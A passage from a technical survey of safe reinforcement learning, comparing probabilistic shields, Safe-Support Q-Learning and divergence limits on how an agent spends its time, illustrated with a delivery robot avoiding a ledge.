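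The experiments covered five simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each setting. In most environments, the method led to about as many violations during training as a shield that used the true probabilities. In a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, however, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The agent had found an imperfect route early on, and the shield kept it on that route because less explored states had wider intervals and therefore looked riskier.

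The length of the lookahead also affects safety and reward. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, and follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield, while with 100 steps none were. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. The delivery robot needs a lookahead of at least two steps, because with only one the shield would detect no risk at the depot, and on the ledge it would detect the risk too late.

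Other recent methods relax the need for a simulator or a model. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a worst-case shield from a fixed dataset. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of future risk, called a backup critic, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. Its theory also covers only deterministic environments, which excludes a robot that falls at random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions, called an option, will finish safely. In a simulated city, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps, with similar task performance.

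### Learning from a policy that stays in a safe set

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) avoids unsafe exploration without a separate shield. A behaviour policy $\pi_b$ collects all the training data, and the method assumes that $\pi_b$ never leaves a set of safe states. This policy doesn't have to perform well, but it has to be random enough to explore the safe set. It can come from hand-written rules, an existing controller or a dataset of safe runs.

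The agent learns Q-values from these data with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ for choosing actions differently from $\pi_b$. When there are finitely many actions, the best policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

Here $\tilde\pi_b$ is a smoothed version of the behaviour policy that gives every action at least a small probability. The penalty compares actions within each state, so it doesn't directly limit the state distribution.

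Without the smoothing, the method would work much like a shield, because the agent could never take an action that $\pi_b$ never takes. If no action of $\pi_b$ can lead out of the safe set, no policy restricted to those actions can leave it. Smoothing removes this guarantee for the learned policy, although data collection still uses the original $\pi_b$. Suppose the delivery robot's behaviour policy always takes the detour, and smoothing replaces 10% of it with random choice. If both routes had the same estimated value, the learned policy would take the short route on 5% of trips and fall in 22% of shifts. The robot could not learn from its data that the short route is worse, because the data include no falls.

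Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation allows a small probability of unsafe visits in practice. They tested it on FrozenLake, a 4 by 4 grid with holes, and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. In CartPole, they counted tilts above 9 degrees as unsafe, and the method had a lower share of unsafe episodes than existing methods at most levels of reward. With continuous actions and a behaviour policy learned from data, it was too cautious and earned little reward. For FrozenLake, they wrote one behaviour policy by hand and gave zero probability to actions that lead into holes, which requires the same knowledge as building a shield.

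### Shields compared with limits on averages

| | Shield for a "never" rule | Shield with a risk budget | Cost budget | Divergence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it holds | From the first step of training | From the first step of training | Usually only after training | Usually only after training |
| What it covers | Every run | The probability of a violation in a run | The average over runs | The average over runs |
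| Knowledge of the dynamics | Which outcomes are possible | Their probabilities, or bounds on them | None, if the agent can learn from violations | None, if the agent can learn from violations |
| What it can express | Forbidden states, order of events | The same, with a tolerated risk | Expected total of a harm | Proportions of time, similarity to a policy |

The entries for shields assume a correct model. If the agent has to learn the model by exploring, it can violate the requirement during training, as happens in the early rounds under density limits. Some methods for cost budgets, such as Li and colleagues' algorithm, also work during training.

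If the target gives F a share of zero, a policy that meets a finite KL limit also avoids F on every run. Unlike a "never" shield, the limit doesn't require the designer to list the possible outcomes, but the robot may fall many times before it learns to stay off the ledge.

Shields are poorly suited to enforcing proportions. A rule such as "spend a quarter of the time in each corridor in the long run" can't be violated in finitely many steps, because the robot can always make up the difference later. A shield can enforce a fixed version, such as "spend at most 30 of the next 100 steps in corridor A", by counting steps and visits. The two counts have 5,151 possible combinations for one corridor, and about 177,000 if the shield also counts visits to a second, whereas a divergence limit needs only one number per corridor.

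### Combining a shield with a target distribution

A designer can use a shield to keep the agent out of forbidden states and a divergence to control how it divides its time among the rest. Alshiekh and colleagues show that an environment with a shield is still an ordinary MDP, whose states also include the shield's memory, so the methods for divergence penalties and limits still apply. Blocking an action in a state sets the occupancy measure of that state-action pair to zero, which shrinks the polytope of reachable measures.

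In the original building, blocking the short route leaves only one policy, so adding a divergence limit cannot improve the robot's behaviour. Suppose the building has the goods lift from earlier, which gives a reward of 0.8 per trip and which other people also need. The designer wants the robot to split its trips evenly between the lift and the detour, so the target is half the time at the depot and a quarter each in the lift and on the detour. Without a divergence limit, the shielded robot would always take the lift, for an average reward of 0.400 per step. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets it spend at most 35% of its time in the lift, which lowers the average reward to 0.370. The shield prevents falls whatever limit the designer chooses.

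The target has to be reachable under the shield. If the designer instead asked for a quarter of the time on the ledge, every shielded policy would have a total variation distance of at least 0.25 from the target, and none could meet a limit of 0.1. A penalty would still produce a policy, but it would reward the robot for trying to reach the ledge, so a shield that replaces unsafe actions would have to replace the robot's actions repeatedly.

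A designer can get a reachable target by running a trusted policy under the shield and recording its state distribution. They can also set the frequencies of blocked actions to zero in the flow equations and find the solution closest to the distribution they wanted. If the shield has memory, the calculation must include the shield's states. For example, a robot that must check its brakes before each trip to the ledge spends extra time at the depot, so a target based on a robot without this rule may be unreachable.

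With a shield in place, the designer no longer needs an infinite KL divergence to keep the agent out of F. The designer can instead use total variation or the Wasserstein distance, which stay finite and are easier to train with, even though either would allow some falls without the shield. Limiting divergence from a trusted policy can also discourage harmful behaviour that no rule covers. Alshiekh, Brorholt and their colleagues trained agents on rewards without a divergence term, so their experiments don't show how well an agent learns with both a shield and a divergence term.
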